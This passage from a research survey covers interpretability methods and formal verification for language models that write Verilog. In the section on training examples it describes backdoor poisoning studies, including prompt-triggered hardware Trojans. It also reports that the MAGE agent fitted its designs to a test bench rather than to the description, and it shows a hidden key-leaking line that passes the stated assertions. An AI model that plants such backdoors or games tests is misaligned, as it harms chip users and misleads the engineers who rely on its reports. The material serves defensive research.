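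| Run | Logit difference | Probability of `negedge` |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Active-low" | 4.0 | 98% |
| "Active-high" | −3.0 | 5% |
| "Active-high", with one head's output from the "active-low" run | 2.2 | 90% |

The two specifications differ in their effect by 7.0, and patching the head restores

$$\frac{2.2 - (-3.0)}{4.0 - (-3.0)} = \frac{5.2}{7.0} \approx 74\%$$

of that. Measured by probability, the same patch restores 91%, so a percentage means little unless the researcher also states the measure.

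The result supports a narrow causal claim. For these two specifications, at this token, the head's output carries information about how they differ, and it affects the later layers strongly enough to reverse the choice.

The percentages restored by patching different heads need not add up to 100%, so the 74% figure is not the head's share of responsibility for the choice. For example, if a second head passes the same information to the first, patching only the second might restore 60%. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model needs the head. To test that, the researcher could copy the head's output in the other direction, from the "active-high" run into the "active-low" run. If the logit difference fell only from 4.0 to 3.5, other components could evidently supply the information.

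The head might simply copy the word "low" forward, whatever it refers to, rather than represent reset polarity. A specification with an active-low enable signal and an active-high reset would separate these possibilities, since a head that only copies the word would push the model towards the wrong edge. The researcher should also check the next line, because a model that writes `negedge rst` and then `if (rst)` has picked the right keyword for an active-low reset but then treats the reset as active-high. A head that matters for one pair of specifications may do little for the next, so the researcher needs to test many pairs.

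The closest evidence for HDL models comes from CASS-RTL, in which Akyash and colleagues masked attention heads and measured overall correctness. They did not trace any particular token.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs try to map many steps of a computation at once. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains, the method builds a replacement model in which transcoders stand in for the MLPs. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it reproduces what an MLP computes instead of rebuilding its own input. For one prompt, the graph connects the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. The weight of a connection from feature $s$ to feature or output $t$ is

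$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is its linear influence on $t$. If a feature for "active-low" had an activation of 2.0 and an influence of 0.6 on the logit of `negedge`, it would add 1.2 to that logit.

According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the replacement model keeps the attention weights fixed. A graph might therefore show that information moved from "low" to the position before `negedge`, but not why a head attended to "low". Picking the right word is the difficult part when a specification contains both an active-low enable and an active-high reset. The graph also describes an approximation of the model, so researchers have to confirm its important connections by intervening in the original model.

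### Tracing a security judgement in C

Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, used this kind of tool to study how a model detects security flaws in software. They had Gemma-2-2b label 472 C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable, and ranked its attention heads by

$$I_h = (\bar m_{\text{vul}} - \bar m_{\text{safe}}) + 0.5\,(\bar H_{\text{safe}} - \bar H_{\text{vul}}).$$

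Here $\bar m$ is the average of a head's largest attention weight, and $\bar H$ is the average entropy of its weights, which is higher when the head spreads its attention more widely. The top five heads all have negative scores, led by head 2 in layer 5 with −0.49, so they focus more sharply in safe code. Al Atiiq and colleagues call them "safety detectors" and conclude that the model labels code vulnerable when these heads detect no familiar safe pattern.

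Differences in function length could also produce these scores. Al Atiiq and colleagues counted roughly 25,000 to 220,000 active units in vulnerable functions and 5,000 to 15,000 in safe ones. These counts are presumably totals over all the tokens in a function, which would mean the vulnerable functions were much longer. A head that divides its attention among more tokens tends to have a lower maximum weight and a higher entropy, and so a negative score, whether or not it recognises safe code. The researchers balanced the number of functions in each class but do not report matching their lengths.

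They ranked neurons in four layers by average activation on vulnerable code minus average activation on safe code, and selected the top 20 in layer 7. Like the ranking of heads, this ranking only compares activations. The claim that the model uses 16% of its capacity comes from a single function with a buffer overflow, whose graph had 1,597 of 9,944 nodes active.

The causal evidence comes from ablations on functions that the model had originally labelled correctly.

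| Ablated component | Vulnerable functions, still correct | Safe functions, still correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| Top 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

These results count against the idea of safety detectors. If the model labelled code vulnerable whenever such heads detected nothing, disabling one should make it reject more safe code. With head 2 in layer 0 disabled, one of the five top-ranked heads, the model rejected only 4.9% of the safe functions and missed 38.5% of the vulnerable ones. The table leaves out the heads in layers 5 and 7 that Al Atiiq and colleagues consider the main safety detectors, and it has no random heads or neurons for comparison.

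The percentages are consistent with 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those are all the functions the model labelled correctly, it found only 35% of the vulnerable ones, so the analysis describes a rather poor detector.

In a further experiment, described as activation patching, the average activation of safe functions was inserted into runs on vulnerable ones. At layer 14, this changed more than 45% of the labels. The activations there evidently affect the label, but the functions averaged can differ from the vulnerable one in length and subject as well as in safety. The two reset specifications differ in only one word, so patching between them makes it clearer what caused a change.

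### Where a model hesitates

At individual Verilog tokens, researchers have measured uncertainty instead of causes. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p_v$, the entropy of its choice is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v.$$

It is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely.

In *DecoRTL*, Akyash, Azar and Kamali (2025) measured a Qwen2.5 model's entropy on one prompt for ordinary prose and one for a simple Verilog module. Entropy was lower on average for Verilog, with peaks around control words such as `if` and `always` and closing words such as `endmodule`. One prompt of each kind is too few to establish a pattern. In *EARL*, Shi and Gao (2025) analysed more than 210,000 tokens from a DeepSeek model they had fine-tuned on Verilog. More than 80% of the tokens had an entropy below 0.15. Entropy was highest at tokens that control branching and timing, including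 `posedge`, but close to 0 at `endmodule`.

This disagreement matters for the reset example. DecoRTL uses its analysis to adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model produces less likely tokens. It lowers the temperature by 0.1 before tokens it classes as structural and raises it by 0.1 before operators. It classes `posedge` and `negedge` as structural, so it treats them as syntax the model should write predictably. Shi and Gao's results suggest that the model is making a decision about the circuit at these tokens. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, which helps only if that token is correct.

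With this adjustment, CodeLlama 7B passed 25.6% of VerilogEval, compared with 18.5% to 19.2% at fixed temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Oddly, changing the temperature everywhere made little difference, while small local changes added more than six points. Perhaps a higher temperature improves the choice of operators but worsens the choice of keywords, so the effects cancel when both change together. Swapping the adjustments for the two classes would test whether the classification matters.

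DecoRTL also penalises candidate tokens that resemble the other likely candidates. With both changes to how tokens are picked, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score rose from 37.1% to 54.4%. CASS-RTL, which reports the same baseline, changed the model's activations by steering attention heads and got a smaller gain, to 48.7%.

But entropy does not explain a choice. In the invented reset example, entropy is 0.09 with "active-low" and 0.19 with "active-high", so the model is confident both times even though it makes opposite choices. Entropy can help a researcher find tokens worth tracing, but it will miss mistakes the model makes confidently.

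### Why has nobody traced a Verilog token?

A search of preprints found no study that applies gradient attribution, activation patching, attribution graphs or influence estimates for training examples to a model writing an HDL, though it may have missed work that uses different terms. The reasons are probably mostly practical. Attribution graphs need transcoders trained for the specific model, and public tools offer graphs only for selected models, so a researcher studying CodeV would probably have to train new transcoders. Patching needs pairs of prompts that differ in one known property of the circuit, whereas VerilogEval and CVDP score complete answers. Most work on HDL models is also meant to raise pass rates, and tracing a generated reset to its causes would not do that by itself.

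The reset experiment is still possible despite these obstacles. Patching does not require transcoders, a short program could generate hundreds of paired specifications, and the steering studies have already changed the outputs of individual heads in an open model.

### Training examples

The model may also write `negedge` because of what it learned in training. An example influenced the choice if training without that example would have changed it. Retraining a model once for every example is far too expensive, so influence methods use gradients. In the simplest version, the influence of training example $z$ on an output $y$, given prompt $x$, is

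$$I(z) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Multiplied by the size of a training step, this estimates how much one more step on $z$ would raise the log-probability of $y$.

A method that needs less computation is to search the training data for code that resembles the output. This works best when there is a single source, as with memorised designs. A line such as `always @(posedge clk or negedge rst_n)` appears in many files, and removing any one of them would change almost nothing, even though the model learned the pattern from them collectively. For such a line, a researcher would do better to estimate the influence of a group of examples, such as all modules with active-low resets.

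Poisoning the training data deliberately makes attribution easier to test, because the experimenter knows which examples are malicious. In *SafeTune*, Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) tested a defence by fine-tuning two models on a mixture of ordinary designs and designs with hardware Trojans. One filter scored the wording of each prompt, and another used a graph network to look for Trojans in the code. A separate step paraphrased the user's prompt when the model was in use. The table shows how often prompts containing a trigger still produced a Trojan.

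| Defence | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Filtered training data | 91% | 94% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 37% | 40% |
| Both | 33% | 37% |

Paraphrasing reduced the attacks far more than filtering did, so the wording of the prompt was an important cause. Filtering may have had little effect because the filters missed most of the malicious examples, or because a few remaining ones were enough to teach the behaviour. Rezakhani and colleagues do not report how many malicious examples the filters removed, and they do not test a model trained only on ordinary designs. If the trigger prompts describe suspicious hardware, such a model might sometimes generate it too, and the malicious training examples would then explain only part of the success rate.

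Filters like these flag examples that look malicious but don't estimate what the model learned from them. An influence method would start from a Trojan in the output and rank the training examples by their effect on it. Researchers could then check the ranking against the known malicious examples.

Rezakhani and colleagues say filtering does not reduce code quality, but their evidence is uncertain. Qwen's three VerilogEval scores are identical with and without filtering. Its pass@1 of 37.1% and pass@10 of 50.6% also match the scores DecoRTL reports for Qwen without any fine-tuning. Different training data would normally change at least a few answers.

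Researchers have also traced backdoors to components in general language models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues) reports that ablating about 3% of attention heads cut the attack success rate by more than 90%. The result identifies where the model processes the trigger, but not which training examples led it to respond.

A harmless version of data poisoning could test all three kinds of attribution on a Verilog model. A researcher could add a few hundred modules that always pair a made-up project name with an active-low reset to the fine-tuning data, then train a second model without those modules. When the first model writes `negedge` for a prompt that mentions the project but not the reset polarity, a good input method should point to the project name, and a good influence method should rank the added modules highest. Ablating the heads selected by a good component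 method should bring the first model's choice closer to the second model's without changing its response to an explicit "active-low" or "active-high".

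## How could simulators and equivalence checkers test for circuit understanding?

A Verilog simulator computes the value of every signal at every clock cycle, and an equivalence checker can prove that two designs behave identically. Researchers who study how models represent English have no comparable tool for computing what a sentence means. With the Verilog tools, a researcher can label activations with exact facts about a circuit, rewrite the code without changing the circuit's behavior, and work out in advance what an intervention should do. No published study appears to have combined these steps on a model that writes an HDL, but a very small design can show how such a test would work.

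### A two-bit counter

```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset)       q <= 2'd0;
    else if (enable) q <= q + 2'd1;
```

The register `q` has two bits, so it holds 0, 1, 2 or 3, and incrementing 3 gives 0. The reset is synchronous and takes priority over the enable signal. The next-state table lists the value of `q` after a clock edge for every combination of inputs and previous value.

| Inputs | Old `q` = 0 | Old `q` = 1 | Old `q` = 2 | Old `q` = 3 |
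|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| `reset` = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `reset` = 0, `enable` = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| `reset` = 0, `enable` = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A simulator reports `q` as unknown until the first reset. Suppose a reset has just set it to 0 and four more cycles follow.

| Cycle | `reset` | `enable` | `q` after the edge | Enabled cycles so far, modulo 4 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
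| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows the values given by a shortcut that counts enable signals and ignores resets. The shortcut is right in two cycles out of four, twice the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common values.

The shortcut would score even higher on many test inputs. If each of eight cycles has a 50% chance of an enable signal and, independently, a 10% chance of a reset, the shortcut is right about 73% of the time, because it makes no mistakes before the first reset. Always answering 0 is right about 34% of the time, because every reset returns the counter to 0. A probe with 70% accuracy would look impressive against a 25% baseline, but it would not be evidence that the model tracks resets. Researchers can avoid this mistake by scoring the probe separately on the cycles where the shortcut is wrong.

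### Where the labels come from

The researcher needs many designs besides this one, because a model has probably seen two-bit counters in training and may reproduce 0, 1, 2, 3 from memory. Some designs could count in steps of 3 or reset to 2, and others could be four-state machines with random transitions. The generator that Wu and colleagues built for LLM-FSM already creates random state machines and writes a test bench for each one. For every transition, the generator finds a path from the reset state to the transition's starting state, then adds inputs that trigger the transition. Random inputs alone might never reach some transitions.

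Each prompt contains a module, one line of inputs per cycle, and a request for the final value of `q`. A simulator supplies the labels for the probes. The natural token to probe is the last one on each input line, because by then the model has read everything that determines `q` in that cycle but has not yet written a value. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses a similar design for a sequential task with polynomials, using separate probes for the current state, the next state and the final answer at several token positions.

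A linear probe with four outputs is a sensible start, but the model may organise the computation differently. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied models that had learned to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps, and found that they consistently learned one of two mechanisms. One resembles an associative scan, which merges neighbouring updates into larger ones instead of applying them one at a time. The other first rules out some of the answers using parity (roughly, whether the number of swaps is even or odd), then finishes with a scan.

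Both have counterparts in the counter. The low bit of `q` is the parity of the number of enabled cycles since the last reset. A model that tracked only this bit would have to guess between two values and would score about 50%, so the researcher should probe the two bits separately. In a scan, the combined effect of any stretch of cycles is either "add *k*" or "set to *k*", with *k* from 0 to 3. For example, cycles 3 and 4 in the trace combine to "set to 1". A middle layer might hold this combined update before it holds any value of `q`, and a probe for `q` would fail there even though the model was computing correctly. The simulator can also supply labels for combined updates by running each stretch from all four starting values.

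### Is the probe doing the counting?

Chen and colleagues note that part of a probe's accuracy can come from its own capacity to learn the task. Researchers can test for this, as Jin and Rinard did, by changing what the code means while keeping the text and activations the same. For example, if the new rule gives `enable` priority over `reset`, the same inputs produce different values. If a new probe learns these values as easily as the original ones, the activations probably hold little more than the list of inputs.

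The replacement rule should do more than relabel the states. Counting down from 0, for example, only swaps the labels 1 and 3, so a probe that reads the true state could learn the new labels perfectly. The control would then wrongly suggest that the model does not represent the state.

The test also needs a text-only baseline, because the same kind of classifier trained directly on the input signals and their positions may do well on a sequence of four cycles. The activations are interesting only if a classifier trained on them does better than this baseline on designs held out of training.

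### Different text, same circuit

Next, the researcher trains the probe on one way of writing the counter and tests it on others. The table shows `q` for the inputs in the trace.

| Code in the clocked block | `q` after cycles 1 to 4 |
|---|---|
| `if (reset) q <= 2'd0; else if (enable) q <= q + 2'd1;` | 1, 2, 0, 1 |
| `q <= reset ? 2'd0 : {q[1] ^ (enable & q[0]), q[0] ^ enable};` | 1, 2, 0, 1 |
| `if (enable) q <= q + 2'd1; else if (reset) q <= 2'd0;` | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
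| `if (reset) q <= 2'd0; else if (enable) q <= q + 2'd3;` | 3, 2, 0, 3 |

The second version describes the same counter as the first, one bit at a time. The third and fourth are worded much like the first but describe different circuits. A probe that reads the register's value should work on all four without retraining, while a probe that detects familiar phrases should give nearly the same outputs for the first and fourth. As with the register swap, no single pair is enough, because on these inputs the third version produces the same values as the shortcut that ignores resets. If `enable` were 0 in cycle 3, the third version would give 1, 2, 0, 1 and the shortcut would give 1, 2, 2, 3.

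For the counter, a researcher can check equivalence by hand, since there are only 16 combinations of two inputs and four states. The first and third versions differ in three of them. For larger designs, Wu and colleagues use Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, to build a miter, a combined circuit that feeds the same inputs to both designs and sets a flag if their outputs differ. A solver then searches for an input sequence that sets the flag. If it finds one, the researcher can use those inputs in the prompt, since they distinguish the two designs. If it finds none, Wu and colleagues accept the pair as equivalent for all the executions the checker explored, which may not amount to a full proof.

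### Changing the state inside the model

Success so far would show that `q` is available in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this distinction well established. A causal test needs an intervention with a precise prediction, and the simulator can supply that prediction.

Suppose the researcher asks the model to write a test bench with the expected value of `q` after each cycle. At the end of the input line for cycle 1, the researcher replaces the part of the activation that encodes `q` = 1 with the part from another run that encodes `q` = 3. The researcher also sets the register to 3 at the same point in the simulator and continues the simulation. The expected value after cycle 2 changes from 2 to 0. The expected values after cycles 3 and 4 are still 0 and 1, because the reset in cycle 3 erases the difference.

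The reset therefore acts as a control. If the model's test bench changes in cycle 2 but not later, the intervention behaved like a change to the register. If the values after the reset also change, the intervention disturbed something else. As with patching the choice between `negedge` and `posedge`, the researcher should repeat the test on many input sequences and report both the logits and the values the model writes.

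A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because a transformer has access to all the earlier input lines. It could count the enable signals since the most recent reset and take the remainder modulo 4. This method gives the right answer for every input sequence without using any intermediate value of `q`, so changing one would have no effect.

The same approach works for the design itself. If a direction in the activations represents "reset takes priority over enable", reversing it while the model writes the counter should produce the third version in the table. An equivalence checker can confirm that the new code matches that version. This check is stricter than the measures in the steering studies, which record whether a design passes its tests but not whether it fails in the predicted way. Repeating the experiment with random directions of the same length would show how often an arbitrary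 disturbance produces the third version.

The researcher should also check whether the same heads matter for equivalent versions of a module. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing the prompts can markedly change which model components researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour.

### A worked precedent in Sudoku

Most parts of this test have already worked in a small model trained only on Sudoku. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*) trained an eight-layer transformer on written-out Sudoku solutions, in which each token places one digit in one cell. It solved 97.5% of 150,000 unseen puzzles. A program can compute every fact about the board at every step, as it can for a circuit.

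Linear probes trained at the token that follows the Sudoku clues identified the digit in each cell with only about 80% accuracy. Another 243 probes, which tested whether a given digit was present in a given row, column or box, were exactly right in the middle layers. The model evidently organises the board by the groups that Sudoku's rules apply to rather than by cell.

The geometry of the activations supports this reading. A digit is a candidate for an empty cell if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box. If the model represents candidacy as the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for the row, column and box, then the candidate directions for two cells should have a cosine of 1/3 if the cells share one of these groups and 2/3 if they share two. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65.

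They then traced the constraints to attention heads. Several heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one row, column or box, or to a band of three. They projected each head's output onto the possible next tokens and found that a head lowers the logits of digits already present in its region and raises those of absent digits. To test this causally, they replaced the output of three heads with its average and measured how the logits of illegal placements changed.

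| Region of the ablated head | Change in that region | Change in a comparable region |
|---|---:|---:|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Removing a region's head weakened protection against illegal moves in that region but not in the comparison regions. Another experiment examined 91 last-layer neurons, each of which activates when a particular cell has only one candidate left. On boards with two such cells, ablating the neurons for one cell lowered the probability of its correct digit by 0.59 and slightly raised the logit for the other cell. None of the Verilog studies has a control this specific.

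The patching evidence is less clear. Kniazev and Fijalkow changed the row, column and box directions to indicate that a digit was already present, and the model's first choice changed in 99% of cases. But the same patch changed the first choice almost as often at the earliest layer they tested, where they say this representation does not yet exist. Patching random directions would show how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone. They acknowledge that they tested only one patching method, one architecture and one puzzle.

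The most useful lesson for the counter comes from the failure of the cell probes, which shows why a researcher should compare several ways of describing the state. A model might represent the number of enable signals since the last reset instead of the value of `q`. If that number rises along a single direction, a linear probe cannot read `q` from it, because 0, 4 and 8 all correspond to the same value of `q`.

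### A board fills up, but a counter starts again

In Sudoku, a placed digit stays on the board unless the solver backtracks, and the order of the clues makes no difference. An attention head can check whether a row contains a 5 by looking for one anywhere in the earlier text. In the counter, the effect of an enable signal depends on the current value, and a reset makes all earlier signals irrelevant.

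*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes this difference by sorting tasks into four levels. At the lowest level, a variable receives a value only once, similar to filling a Sudoku board without backtracking. At the second, a variable can receive new values, as the register `reg8` does when it loads them from outside. At the third, a variable can change based on its own old value, as the counter does when it computes `q + 1` from `q`. At the highest, variables can exchange values, as five registers would if their inputs selected which two to swap.

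The paper cites earlier proofs, by Li and Cotterell and by Jerad and colleagues, that standard fixed-precision transformers can solve only the lowest level for inputs of every length, although this depends on how one models their arithmetic. It also proves that an idealised transformer whose precision grows with input length can solve the first three. These theorems concern a single solution for all lengths, so they do not rule out success on a counter that runs for four or eight cycles. In experiments, leading commercial models did well on the two lower levels, but their accuracy on the two higher levels fell sharply as the sequences got longer. None of the pretrained models robustly solved the level that contains the counter. A researcher should therefore vary the number of cycles and expect the answers, and perhaps the internal state, to become wrong at some point.

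Probe accuracy can also depend on when it is measured. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied their probes to later steps of a solution without retraining, accuracy fell towards zero, but the AUC in the middle layers stayed at 1.0, so the information was still there. The probes' original thresholds no longer fitted because, as the board filled up, nearly every digit was present in nearly every group. A fixed threshold could likewise make a stable representation of a counter's value seem to fade, because the value 0 is more common in some cycles than others.

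### When do two explanations count as the same?

Even if the whole test succeeded, some formal results limit what the researcher could claim about which algorithm the model runs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a proof that one mechanism in a network can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several mechanisms. It also cites a result that, under mild assumptions, any network counts as an implementation of any algorithm if the map between the two can be arbitrarily complex. The second result is a strong reason to keep the probes simple.

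Their own work asks whether two models share an interpretation, without requiring anyone to describe it. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their theorems connect the distance between two interpretations, $d_{\text{interp}}$, to the distance between the models' activations, $d_{\text{repr}}$, which measures how poorly a linear map predicts one model's activations from the other's:

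$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - e}{L + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; d_{\text{repr}} + e + 2\omega + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2.$$

The term $e$ combines the difference between the models' outputs with the errors in treating each layer's activations as a linear function of the output and the output as a linear function of each layer's activations. $L$ limits how much a small change in the mechanism can change the activations, and $\omega$ is the error in recovering the relevant parts of the mechanism from the activations. Each $\kappa$ measures how different the implementations of one interpretation can be. The left side means that very different activations imply different interpretations, and the right side means that similar activations imply similar interpretations, but only if the other terms are small.

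Some of the assumptions hold for the counter, since a researcher can give two models the same prompts and measure how far their outputs differ. Others are doubtful. Activations for a Verilog module also contain port names and formatting, which nobody could predict from the value of `q`, so $e$ would be large unless the researcher first isolated the relevant components. A broad interpretation such as "the model follows the next-state table" also makes $\kappa$ large, because it covers both a model that updates `q` cycle by cycle and one that finds the last reset and counts from there. The researcher could then learn little from the upper bound about which method a model uses.

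The method may still be useful in practice. Sun and Toneva designed six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and made 100 networks for each. Their score for comparing networks ranges from 0 to 1, and was high for networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. A similar collection of counters, with known algorithms that all give correct answers, would show whether the method can distinguish updating cycle by cycle from counting since the last reset.

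Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that an algorithm can reliably verify a limit on the error of an SAE or transcoder for every activation within a box around a given one. The algorithm compares the original component and its replacement on the same inputs, much as a miter compares two circuits, but it bounds their difference instead of proving that there is none. Despite its title, the paper does not prove that mechanistic explanation is difficult.

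This guarantee would matter if the researcher used SAE features to find the counter's state, but it doesn't apply to a linear probe, which replaces nothing in the model. It also covers only one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff say the boxes they can verify are still too small to link the layers into a guarantee for a whole model. In GPT-2, the error grew in later layers, although training an SAE with verification in mind cut the verified bound by about 90%.

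Researchers have found that paraphrasing a sentence often changes which features are most active. This result is hard to interpret for English text, because a synonym can slightly change the meaning and the model's prediction may change too. In Verilog, a researcher can rule out a change in meaning by proving that two modules describe the same circuit, but the model's prediction may still change.

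### Larger designs, slower proofs and written reasoning

A positive result on a two-bit counter would support a claim only about designs of similar size. To test larger designs, a researcher could use the generator used for LLM-FSM, which can already produce much larger state machines, and measure how probe accuracy and the effects of interventions change with the number of states and cycles. A negative result on the counter would be more general, because a model that does not represent two bits over four cycles is unlikely to simulate a processor internally.

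An explanation of a small HDL model might carry over to a larger model in the same family, but the researcher would have to test this for each task. Sun and Toneva compared models on choosing the right name to complete a sentence. They found high agreement among Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but much lower agreement between the Pythia and GPT-2 families.

Equivalence checking can also be slow, which is a more practical problem. Wu and colleagues report about 30 seconds per state machine, which made checking the slowest part of their process. At that rate, the 1,411 candidates that reached this stage take almost 12 hours of computation, though the checks can run in parallel. Trying every combination of state and input quickly becomes impractical as circuits grow. The counter has 16 combinations, `reg8` has 262,144, and a chain of four copies of `reg8` has more than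 four trillion. Solvers avoid listing them all, but a proof for a large design can still take too long.

Only the claim that two versions of a circuit are equivalent requires a checker. The labels come from simulation, which remains practical for much larger designs than a checker can handle. A researcher can also avoid the checker by using only changes that always preserve behaviour, such as consistently renaming internal signals or reordering independent `always` blocks. This narrower range of rewrites would make the test easier for a probe to pass.

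The most serious objection is that a model that fails to track `q` in a single pass might succeed if it works through the circuit in writing, starting with "after cycle 1, q = 1". *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides some evidence for this difference, using activations copied from a model's written reasoning into a run that answers directly. On average, 17% of the copied activations recovered the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Some activations from the reasoning therefore contained information that the direct run lacked, so failure in a single pass doesn't show that the model cannot follow the circuit at all.

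The test can be adapted to models that write down each value, which only have to apply one entry of the next-state table at a time. The researcher can change a written 1 to a 3, instead of editing the activations, and use the simulator to predict the values that follow. If the model's later values match the prediction, the model is using the written steps in its computation. The test doesn't show how the model internally gets from one written value to the next. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) examines state tracking with written steps, but only in models similar to GPT-2.

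## Is it enough to verify the circuit without looking inside the model?

Researchers can use simulators and equivalence checkers to study a model, but a design team can also run them directly on the circuit the model wrote. If the circuit passes, the team may see no reason to care what happened inside the model.

### The case for checking only the circuit

A Verilog module has an exact meaning, so a tool can check it without knowing who or what wrote it. Chip companies find mistakes in their engineers' code without studying how the engineers think. A formal proof is also much stronger evidence than a probe of the model, because the proof covers every reachable state of the circuit, while a probe can be wrong about any particular design.

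The stepwise refinement method of Li and colleagues takes this position furthest. A model first translates the request into a formal contract. It then proposes design decisions one at a time, such as how to split a task into cases, and a program turns each decision into code only after Dafny, a tool for verified programming, has proved that the step is sound. The result is a chain

$$\text{contract} \sqsubseteq \text{version}_1 \sqsubseteq \cdots \sqsubseteq \text{code},$$

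where $P \sqsubseteq Q$ means that $P$ permits everything $Q$ can do. An unreliable model makes the search longer, but it cannot get an unsound step accepted.

On 210 benchmark problems without known defects, this method passed 202 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 201 with Gemini 4 Argon. A single request to the same models passed 198 and 200, respectively. The pass rates are almost the same, so the main benefit is the proof that comes with each design.

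### What a proof leaves out

Engineers state what they want proved as assertions. These two describe `reg8`, the eight-bit register with a reset and an enable signal:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) reset |=> q == 8'd0);
assert property (@(posedge clk) !reset && enable |=> q == $past(d));
```

The sign `|=>` means "then, at the next clock edge", and `$past(d)` is the value of `d` one edge earlier. Both assertions are true of `reg8`, and they would still be true if someone added `else if (d == 8'hA5) q <= key;` to the end of its `if` statement, where `key` is a secret stored elsewhere on the chip. The added line acts only when `reset` and `enable` are both 0, a case neither assertion covers. A third assertion, that `q` otherwise keeps its value, would expose the leak.

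Simulation can miss such a line too. If the trigger were a 32-bit value, a million random test cycles would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of producing it. An equivalence check against a trusted version would find the line, but a new design often has no trusted version.

Even a careful contract can permit a useless circuit. In an example from Li and colleagues, a circuit finds the greatest common divisor of the numbers in two registers. The contract requires that this divisor never change. A circuit that never changes either register meets that requirement, so an engineer who checked only the contract would still get a valid proof. Li and colleagues recognize this and separately prove that the sum of the registers shrinks until the two are equal.

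A wrong circuit can also pass its tests. In nine of the benchmark problems that Li and colleagues audited, the test bench contradicts the written description. Using Gemini 4 Argon, MAGE, an agent that tests and repairs its own designs, passed one of the nine when it could not use the benchmark's test bench and eight when it could. It had fitted its designs to the tests rather than to the description.

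A functional check cannot detect leaked designs, because it tests how a circuit behaves, not where it came from. If a model reproduces another company's encryption core exactly, the copy passes because it behaves the same way as the original.

### How well do models write assertions?

If checking depends on good assertions, it matters whether models can write them. *FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on three tasks. In the first, the model had to turn an expert's description into an assertion, given the surrounding test code. The second used descriptions of randomly generated logical formulas. For both, a commercial tool checked whether the model's assertion was logically equivalent to the reference. In the third, the model saw only the RTL and had to suggest an assertion worth checking. The assertion counted as correct if the tool could prove it on that design.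 The table shows GPT-4o's results.

| Task | Cases | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts' descriptions | 79 | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| Random formulas, with three examples in the prompt | 300 | 46.7% | 51.2% |
| RTL alone, arithmetic pipelines | 96 | 10.4% | 42.7% |
| RTL alone, FSMs | 96 | 37.3% | 90.0% |

GPT-4o's syntax was correct for 91.1% of the experts' descriptions, so most of its failures there were syntactically correct assertions that checked the wrong thing. In one case, the assertion was supposed to check that an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource among several users, is never in more than one of three conditions at once. GPT-4o's assertion only ruled out all three holding at once, so it missed the three cases in which exactly two hold.

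The 90.0% for FSMs is less impressive than it looks. In one accepted answer, GPT-4o generated an assertion that a four-state machine always leaves state S2 for one of the other three states. The assertion would still hold if the design mixed up those three transitions. The scoring rule also treats the given RTL as correct, so an accurate description of a bug would count as a success.

These results date from May 2024, and tools have since improved them. *From Language to Logic* (2026) presents ProofLoop, an agent that looks up relevant parts of a design and revises its assertions after failed proofs. Its functional score was 82.0% with its tools and 36.1% without them. It also beat the original baselines on the RTL-only task, most clearly on pipelines. Feedback from a prover helps an agent find provable assertions, but the agent still has to work out which behaviour the specification requires.

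### The same mistake in the code and the check

A model that writes both a circuit and its assertions can make the same mistake in both. Suppose the specification says that `reset` takes priority over `enable`, but the model reverses the priority. It writes a register that loads `d` whenever `enable` is 1, and then an assertion that the register does this. A formal verification tool proves the assertion, so the design appears verified to the team even though it violates the specification.

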